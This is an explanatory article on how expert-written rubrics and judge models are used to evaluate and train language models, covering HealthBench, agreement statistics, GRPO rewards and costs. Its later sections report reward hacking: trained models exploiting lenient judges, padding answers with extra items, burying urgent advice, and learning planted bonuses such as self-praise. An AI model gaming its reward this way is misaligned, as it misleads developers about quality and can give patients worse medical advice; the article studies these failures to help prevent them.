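OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and many later rubric sets follow its design. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries, who together covered 49 languages and 26 types of medical training, worked on it over the course of a year. They wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria. The conversations imitate real ones. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some are synthetic, others come from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

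*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI summaries on about 3,500 of the English questions. The questions had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30 per cent of all criteria described errors. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another takes off 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

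To measure agreement, OpenAI had physicians judge whether model answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed the 60,896 verdicts, which came from 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

OpenAI's judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judge scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. Tossing a coin would give about 0.46, since physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met. A developer who replaces a physician with the judge therefore loses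 little consistency, but the physicians weren't very consistent with each other to begin with.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8 per cent of the variation in physicians' verdicts to the particular case, 15.8 per cent to the criterion and only 2.4 per cent to the individual physician, so differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. More detail in the prompt can therefore reduce disagreement, although missing detail explains only about 3 per cent of the variation.

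These figures cover 34 general criteria that many conversations share, not the thousands written for single conversations. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japanese medicine and had two physicians apply the conversation-specific criteria. On a similar measure, the physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The best judge model scored 0.851, but against verdicts that the team had already reviewed and settled, which are easier to match than one physician's opinion.

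While adapting the rubrics, the team also found mistakes in the originals, and these made up over a third of the faults it corrected. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and took off 10 for the same thing, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Another took off 8 points for correct first-aid instructions.

### Rubrics from lawyers and financiers

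Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert edited each task, and then an independent expert approved 93.9 per cent of the criteria.

When two of these experts graded the same answers, their macro-F1 was 0.813, well above the 0.681 for HealthBench's physicians. The better judge models reached about 0.80. The experts may have agreed more than HealthBench's physicians partly because they wrote criteria for each task and tried to make them objective. Agreement among the Japanese physicians, who also used specific criteria, fell between that of the other two groups. The three studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the criteria made the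 difference.

*LexRubric* (2026) contains 12,337 criteria for open-ended legal tasks, or about 19 per task. The experts first agreed on general standards, then added criteria for the facts of each case. Three experts each completed one round of work on every task. The rate was $44 to $74 per expert for the reference answer and rubric. If all three received that amount, they earned $132 to $221 per task in total, near the bottom of the $200 to $2,000 that buyers pay vendors for a finished task. Financial work with realistic files takes longer. *FinEvo-Bench* took about 1,200 hours to produce 20 shared rubrics and the files and reference answers for 120 tasks, or about ten hours per task.

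AI researchers have also written rubrics for their own field. ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their software, has 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria, weighted from 1 for a welcome detail to 3 for a core finding. It has no negative weights, so an answer that covers the core findings loses no points for adding a false one.

### When the score misleads

A good answer can lose points because the rubric's writer didn't foresee it. Hisada and colleagues had a model translate a HealthBench conversation about chest pain, along with its rubric, from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese. Claude Opus 5.5 gave sound advice for Japan: call 119 for an ambulance, avoid driving and consult a telephone advice line. The reply scored 0.51 because the translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised replies that left out aspirin. Under a rubric that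 physicians had adapted to Japan, the same reply scored 0.84. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated ambulance criterion, while 48 met the adapted one.

The author could have written "gives the emergency number for the user's country", but the judge would then have to know the number. Criteria that allow for more good answers often leave more for the judge to work out, so following the advice to make criteria self-contained can mean rejecting some good answers. Such mistakes are also easy to miss in averages. Over all 79 conversations, translated and adapted rubrics ranked the 18 models in much the same order.

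A poor answer can also meet every line. A reply to the man could recommend the ambulance and the rest, warn against driving, not mention anyone else's medicine, and still score 15/15 if it told the father to chew 3,000 mg of aspirin instead of 300. Farrow and colleagues tested how common this is by adding one error to otherwise unchanged answers, without taking the rubric into account. Clinicians judged in 80 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the score most often stayed the same in HealthBench and two similar benchmarks.

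They also calculated how often the original answer outscored the damaged copy, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.60 for HealthBench and close to chance for HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven. The errors that rubrics caught least often included wrong doses and thresholds, which the clinicians agreed were serious. An added criterion against invented evidence caught 91 per cent of the planted cases, but the judge also flagged real studies, especially those too recent to be in its training data. Because the errors were planted, the test measures how well rubrics detect errors, not how often models make them. However, training a model on rubric scores can reward it for errors that the rubrics miss.

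Experienced lawyers may recognise qualities such as depth or persuasive force without being able to specify them in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. When the lawyers compared two answers directly, they chose the one intended to be better 67 per cent of the time. When they used rubrics, that answer scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Rubric scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per judgement, compared with 1.9 for direct comparison.

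But the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that share would lower the 67 per cent to about 56 per cent, hardly better than the rubrics. This correction may be too large, because careful legal work tends to be longer.

Two experts who agree on every verdict can still rank answers differently if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose one reply to the man makes all three recommendations but also suggests a neighbour's heart tablets, and another only tells him to call an ambulance. With the weights above, both score 10/15. If a doctor gave the medicine error −10, the short reply would score higher, by 15/20 to 10/20, but at −2 the long reply would, by 10/12 to 7/12.

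Checks on rubrics rarely test whether experts agree on the weights. Independent experts approved 93.9 per cent of Akyürek and colleagues' criteria as well constructed, accurate and relevant, but they could have approved a criterion while preferring a different weight. Hisada and colleagues had one specialist revise each rubric as a whole before two other physicians reviewed it, partly because combining criteria from several physicians risks contradictions like the +7 and −10 for stopping a medicine. This makes the weights more consistent, but they depend largely on one specialist's judgement of the risks.

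## How rubrics and judge models extend reinforcement learning

When a developer trains a model with a rubric, the judge model's score replaces the score that a program would compute for mathematics or code. The rest of the training stays the same.

### From a request to an update of the model

Suppose the lawyer writes five equally weighted criteria for the summary of the flour contract. The summary should state the price, the term and the notice period, warn of the January price rise, and mention that the contract excludes compensation for late delivery. The model in training writes four summaries, though real runs usually use 8 or 16. The judge model receives the request with one summary and one criterion at a time and answers yes or no, which makes 20 verdicts. A short program then scores each summary by the share of criteria it meets. If one summary meets four criteria, two meet three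 and one meets two, the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Here the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14:

advantage of the best summary = (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.14 ≈ +1.4

The two middle summaries get 0, so they have no effect, and the weakest gets −1.4. The algorithm makes every token of the best summary slightly more likely and every token of the weakest slightly less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and other prompts.

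The model gets one number for a whole summary instead of the separate verdicts, and that number doesn't show that the warning about January put the best summary ahead. If that summary also opened with a greeting, greetings become more likely too. Training can separate the wording that meets criteria from the wording that merely came with it only over many groups. A developer who reads the verdicts gets detailed feedback about which parts of a task went wrong. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) states that rubrics give the model this feedback, but the paper's formula adds the verdicts into a single reward before training uses them.

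Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much the attempts differed. With a longer rubric, scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 would produce the same advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A trivial difference, or an error by the judge, can therefore change the model as much as a large difference in quality.

A rubric allows partial credit. The training prompts of Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data vendor Surge AI, have a median of 19 criteria, and their model met 57.9 per cent of criteria before training. If the criteria were independent, it would meet all 19 about once in 32,000 attempts. A grader that rewarded only perfect answers would then give zero to every answer in nearly every group, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Criteria aren't really independent, so perfect answers would be less rare than that, but with partial credit the model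 can already learn from the difference between meeting 10 criteria and meeting 12.

### One verdict per criterion or one overall mark

A developer can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. A single mark takes one call to the judge, whereas separate verdicts may take seven or more. The judge can also weight an omission differently from one answer to the next. But the mark doesn't show which criteria produced it, and with only ten possible marks, many of the 16 attempts in a group will tie.

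Gunjal and colleagues tried both fixed weights and an overall mark, and got their best results with the overall mark. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. They weighted an essential criterion at 1.0, an important one at 0.7, an optional one at 0.3 and avoiding an error at 0.9. An answer can therefore make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion, which few doctors would accept.

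Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a separate call for each criterion, because a judge that reads several at once may let its verdict on one affect its verdicts on the others. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compromised by putting up to three criteria in each call during training. This reduced the average number of calls per answer from 11.6, with one criterion per call, to 4.3.

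A judge can also compare attempts with each other. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines rewards from such comparisons with curriculum learning, in which the training material follows a planned order. This method improved a model's HealthBench result by 14.6 per cent over the untrained version, more than training with prompt-specific rubrics did. Similarly, *JudgmentBench* found that lawyers picked the intended better answer more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each against a rubric.

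### A test in medicine and science

In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues published one of the more thorough tests of rubric rewards. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions from existing collections, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and wrote 7.5 on average.

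One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting it too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why only part of the deficit should be corrected. GPT-4o didn't have to work out the safe dose, because the reference answer contained it. If the reference answer had been wrong, the rubric would have given points for the same mistake.

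They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a single machine with eight H100 chips. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, they trained the same model in three other ways:

- The judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 without any rubric.
- The judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 after comparing the attempt with the reference answer.
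- The judge applied the same four general criteria, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, to every question.

The question-specific rubrics with an overall mark beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so 31 per cent means a rise from, say, 24 points to about 31. The same rubrics also beat the judge with a reference answer by a small but consistent margin. The four general criteria did worse than the specific ones because they missed what each question required.

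The smaller gain, on the multiple-choice test, is more convincing because each answer is right or wrong regardless of who grades it. GPT-4o-mini scored both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on experts. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and evaluated on another 1,000.

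| What the model was trained on | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark against the expert answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without the expert answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on the expert answer | 35.9 |

In this experiment, expert knowledge mattered more than who wrote the criteria. The model scored highest when another model turned the expert answers into a rubric, and lowest when it was trained to imitate those answers. Showing the answers to the judge without a rubric raised the score by 7.8 points, nearly two-thirds of the best rubric's gain over an unaided judge. When the model writing the rubrics did not see the expert answers, the score fell by 3.9 points.

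The weights mattered surprisingly little. In another comparison, rubrics with labels such as "essential" and "optional" scored 37.2 per cent, and the same rubrics without labels scored 38.8. Leaving out the criteria that described errors made no difference, which Gunjal and colleagues suspect is because models are bad at foreseeing the errors that other models will make. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9. A model wrote these weights and error criteria, so the result doesn't show that a physician's could also be left out.

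### Training on criteria that experts wrote

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a smaller experiment in March 2026 with 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a Meta benchmark of detailed instructions for which experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 321 of the prompts and kept 81 to check its progress. The model made eight attempts at each prompt, Gemini 3 Flash judged them, and training went through the 321 prompts five times.

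The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and then 0.698. The score on 81 other prompts followed the same pattern, rising from 0.756 to 0.795 about halfway through the run and falling to 0.629 by the last check. A developer who kept the final version would have had a worse model than before training.

Even the gain at the halfway point is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts on which they report the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. They also had the original and trained models write new answers and gave these to a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The difference shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which is small enough to be due to chance. Scores rose on 25 prompts and fell on 18. Because both the answers and the judge changed, this check can't show whether the first judge was too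 generous. The trained model's answers were a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain. Style and format improved most, while the model still failed some of the factual criteria.

Mehta and colleagues report much larger gains. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing and planning, with 10 to 40 criteria each. The experts also tested the criteria on a judge model. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The expert who wrote it had to explain that it meant poetic alliteration.

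After training on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as judge, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model met 73.4 per cent of the criteria on the remaining prompts, up from 57.9. A Qwen3 model roughly 60 times its size, without this training, met 73.9 per cent. The training also raised the smaller model's scores from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The model's score for remembering earlier instructions nearly doubled, although every training prompt was a single message. These benchmarks have their own graders, so the gains can't come only from learning to produce answers that GPT-5-mini scores highly.

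The same approach worked for a far larger model that uses software. GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion weights, trained in CoreCraft, a simulated company where it handles customer support. Its success rate rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent on new CoreCraft tasks and from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent on Toolathlon, whose tasks include grading coursework and synchronising databases.

This experiment may have succeeded more clearly than Autorubric's because it had nearly three times as many training prompts and more than twice as many criteria per prompt, and because its model started with more room to improve. But the instruction-following result comes from a single run, and Surge AI sells expert-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues also didn't train the same model on model-written rubrics, so their results are good evidence that expert rubrics work but weaker evidence that only experts could have written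 them.

### What developers disclose

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, four Chinese families of open models. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. Developers often document these practices only partially.

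According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward models with rubric-guided tasks for work that rules and test cases can't check. The model being trained judges its own attempts, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models this way for different fields, then distils more than ten of them into one.

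DeepSeek says that the method needs only a minimal set of human annotations and produces "highly robust scoring", but it gives no measurements alongside these claims. It also says that it "curates" the rubric-guided data, which could mean hiring experts, having models write the criteria, or both. The claim about annotations is therefore weak evidence of how much expert work went into the rubrics.

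### Combining rubrics with checkable answers

Many tasks have a part that a program can check, such as the notice date in the bakery's contract, and other parts that need a rubric. The simplest solution is to compute both scores and combine them. *V-Rubrics* (2026) does this for questions about images, splitting the reward between the final answer and the rubric by a fixed weight. A confirmed serious error cancels the credit for both.

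The choice of weight can decide which attempt gets the higher reward. Suppose one summary has the right date and a rubric score of 0.4, and another has the wrong date and a rubric score of 0.9. If the date and the rubric score count equally, the first summary gets 0.70 and the second gets 0.45. If the date counts for a fifth of the reward, the first gets 0.52 and the second gets 0.72.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei combine grading by program and by judge model in one rubric. They mark each criterion as checkable or not. For a checkable criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a date, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't shown the correct value because it might copy that instead of reporting what the answer contains. A judge model grades the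 remaining criteria.

They also keep lesser criteria, such as an important and an optional one together, from outweighing an essential one. An attempt that fails an essential criterion gets zero reward, however many other criteria it meets. But the model then learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails at least one essential criterion.

Yu and colleagues used three sets of training questions to compare this method with training on the final answer alone, in a Qwen3 model that reads images. This method gave the higher average over 15 benchmarks with each set, at 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4. The gains are modest, but the questions already had checkable answers, and a rubric has the least to add on such questions.

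### What each grading costs

Suppose a rubric costs $600 and a developer uses it to grade 64 attempts in each of five training runs. The rubric then costs about $1.88 for each of the 320 gradings, plus the cost of running the judge. An expert who earns $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each attempt would cost $25 per grading, or $8,000 for all 320.

The rubric saves money only if it is reused enough. At these prices it becomes the cheaper option after 24 gradings, so a developer who used it for a single group of 16 attempts would pay $37.50 per grading and would spend less by hiring the expert. The saving also depends on the expert taking 15 minutes per grading. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric, which would cost about $7.80 at the same wage and move the break-even point to 77 gradings. A rubric also stays useful for five runs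 only if the model still makes mistakes on the task in the fifth.

Running the judge model costs little. Autorubric's training run had 50 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 32 prompts, for a total of 12,800 gradings. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for them, or just under a tenth of a cent each. At $25 per grading, experts would have cost $320,000.

More capable judge models cost far more. Plesner and colleagues measured what it cost to grade HealthBench answers with several models. The two expensive judges received one criterion per call, while the others were given up to three.

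| Judge model | Cost per 1,000 answers graded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 |

Claude Opus 4.6 used about four times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B, so most of the 296-fold difference in cost comes from the price per token. For the 320 gradings in the example, Claude would cost about $43 and Gemma 14 cents. Even $43 is small compared with the $600 cost of a rubric, so a developer who has paid experts for rubrics should choose the judge that trains the best model, almost regardless of price. The price matters much more to developers who use free or model-written rubrics, since the judge may then be the largest part of the grading bill.

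### How good the judge has to be

A good rubric makes up for some of a small judge model's weaknesses. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge in training, the trained model scored 22.0 per cent without rubrics and 26.7 per cent with them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, also using rubrics, the score was 27.9 per cent.

Plesner and colleagues, who all work at the data vendor Handshake AI, studied the question on a larger scale. They screened 52 possible judges and selected 12 for training small Qwen3 models on the medical tasks of HealthBench and the legal and financial tasks of PRBench. Three expensive models then graded the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced 95 per cent of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison, and its grading cost 98.8 per cent less than the expensive models' grading. The cheapest judge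 that met a minimum standard of accuracy produced 82 per cent of the improvement overall, but only 46 per cent on HealthBench's mixture of hard and easier questions.

A judge's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict how well it would work for training. On the hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those models about equally, with an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. Gemma was among the best judges for training, but the model trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge ended up worse than before training. A judge with an F1 of 0.54 still improved the 8-billion-weight model a little but made the smallest model considerably worse.

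The four summaries of the flour contract show how this can happen. Suppose all four state the notice period and the judge overlooks it every time. The scores fall to 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the advantages don't change, so these four mistakes do no harm. Now suppose the judge instead makes just two mistakes, both in favour of the weakest summary, which rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training now encourages the worst summary as strongly as the best.

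Using these low-cost gradings for training thus assumes that the judge ranks attempts at the same prompt roughly as an expert would, and keeps doing so as training changes the answers. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, so they tested only the first part of this assumption. Their reference graders were also models. Two people checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. Plesner and colleagues also didn't use the expensive models as judges in training, so it remains unknown whether a better judge would have produced a better model.

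The trained models had at most 8 billion weights, and many of the judges were much larger. A developer training a leading model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Plesner and colleagues cite a proof that, in evaluation, a judge no stronger than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof doesn't cover training, where a judge only has to rank attempts, but it is a reason not to expect savings of 98.8 per cent when a leading model grades itself.

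## How rubric-based training goes wrong

A grading mistake can spread in reinforcement learning, whereas in an exam it affects only one candidate's mark. When a judge model gives an answer too many points, the algorithm makes that kind of answer more likely, and later answers can earn points from the same mistake. After a few hundred steps, a small flaw in the grading can shape much of what the model writes.

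This happens in two ways. In a judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Suppose the model tells the man whose father has a tight chest to get him to hospital at once. The rubric gives 3 points for saying that the father should not drive himself, and the judge awards them because the warning seems implied. In a rubric gap, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A better judge would withhold the 3 points in the first example but would still give full marks in the second.

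### How often judges credit what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both problems in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from an automated system. Each subject had two runs, one judged by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores weren't used in training. Any difference between the two scores had to come from the judges.

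Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10 per cent of the medical criteria it graded, according to the panel's majority. To see how training affected such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues used checks every 25 steps to list the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted those that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, these rose from 39 per cent of the new credits by weight at first to 65 per cent by the end. In science, they rose from 63 to 75 per cent. These shares are far above 10 per cent because an answer that only seems to meet a criterion raises the score as much as one that does, and is often easier to write. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

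The score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising until the end of training or close to it. But the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 25 to 38 per cent by step 250, then slipped to 36. On HealthBench, with physicians' rubrics and another judge, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap with a newer 8-billion-weight model. They trained it with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the model's answers to hard HealthBench questions every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent, while Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent at step 240 and then declined. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In nearly all their disagreements, GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge. Late in training, it gave credit where Claude did not on about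 40 per cent of criteria, while the reverse happened on at most 3 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort the 53,447 cases in their four runs where a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer gave only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge filled in a claim or a reason that the answer left out, as with the warning about driving. In the other 29 per cent, the answer contained a related idea or only touched on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. Limiting each criterion to one requirement would prevent many errors of the first kind.

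The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against about 3,200 verdicts by experts in each subject, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 and GPT-4o-mini about 0.75. So when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credits, the panel may be wrong. The decline under GPT-4o-mini is more convincing because it also appears on HealthBench.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

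To find gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge and from the original model on 500 prompts. When a panel of three models was given the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel chose the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8.

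The rubrics help explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent was for errors or things to avoid. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer covers more criteria, but it also makes more claims, and some of them are false.

In the comparison without a rubric, however, the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score conciseness separately, which put long answers at a disadvantage. No clinician compared the answers.

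*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a clearer example. A user writes, "My baby has a fever." A small Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics replies with 10,890 characters and fails both criteria that physicians wrote for this case. One of them is that the advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in text. Over the whole test, training raised the model's ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 per cent but lowered its score on physicians' criteria not used in training from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent.

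The researchers blame the practice of adding up points. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item, such as a test or a disease, without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore leave out the most important advice and still get a higher reward by listing extra items.

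Judge errors contributed to this result too. The score on the physicians' criteria fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8 per cent, when the judge was related to the one used in training. In science, two judges that were given no rubric disagreed. Leaving aside ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly 99 per cent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90 per cent. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, so it is fairly certain that training made the medical answers worse, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. The same kind of training improved creative and practical writing. Rubric gaps probably do the most harm in tasks where one correct decision matters more than broad coverage.

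### Length, confidence and the judge's own style

Judge errors are easier to exploit when they follow a pattern. The recent evidence on length is mixed:

- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tests as judges. An older bias, towards an answer's position in a pair, has almost disappeared.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests 21 judges and finds hardly any length bias, though it uses only one rubric and one way of measuring length.
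- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

A developer therefore has to test the judge it plans to use, preferably with its own rubrics.

Judge models also tend to overrate answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds this in most of the judges it compares with human labels, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds it in rubric grading. On medical and coding tasks, the bias is stronger for longer answers and when the judge recognises an answer as its own. In training, the bias does no harm if it raises the score of every attempt in a group equally, but if it grows with length, it makes the longest attempt look best. This is a risk for developers who, like DeepSeek, have a model grade its own attempts.

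There is less evidence on confident wording. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among 12 possible biases and reports that a wide range of them severely affect most judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to confidence by giving answers a bonus for self-praise. Training on medical prompts without the bonus raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent, but training with it lowered the score to 36.1 per cent.

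Wang and colleagues also planted bonuses for particular words, blessings and formats. Models learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They did so sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. By that reasoning, a length bias should be among the first to be exploited, since longer answers usually meet more criteria. The planted bonuses were large and consistent, though, so natural biases may do less damage.

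### Using stronger judges, or several

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected only 15 to 21 per cent of new credits in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The medical model's HealthBench score reached 31.9 per cent and hardly fell afterwards. The loss of overall quality, judged without a rubric, also shrank, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The stronger judge removed most of the judge errors and part of the loss of overall quality, but the original model still won more comparisons in both subjects.

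Using a stronger judge takes no expert time and costs little compared with expert-written rubrics. The medical run required about a million gradings (12,519 prompts, 16 attempts each, five passes). At the prices in Handshake AI's comparison of judges, those gradings would cost about $133,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $450 with Gemma 4 26B.

Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check the results, so they didn't test whether training with several judges works better. A second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but judges often make the same ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a rubric-grading test that compared language models with a specialised judge called Jev. On the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, about 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts made the same error.

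### Changing the rubric

Negative criteria, the obvious way to fill a gap in a rubric, are hard to choose because an answer can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one general criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The researchers also tried having a model sort the criteria into two to five groups. A group earned points only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

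| Training reward | Physicians' criteria (%) | Ordinary HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of criteria, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum of criteria plus the general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups of criteria | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups plus the general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

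Neither change needs many expert hours, and together they recovered about 60 per cent of the loss, but the model still did worse on the physicians' criteria than before training. The judge also applied the general criterion unreliably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the cases in which the judge had faulted the untrained model's answers, and disagreed with 52 per cent of the verdicts. More specific negative criteria would be easier to apply, but an expert would have to write them for each prompt.

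Training the model to imitate example answers published with the same rubric collection raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3 per cent, more than any of these rewards achieved. However, its score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell by 5.7 points.

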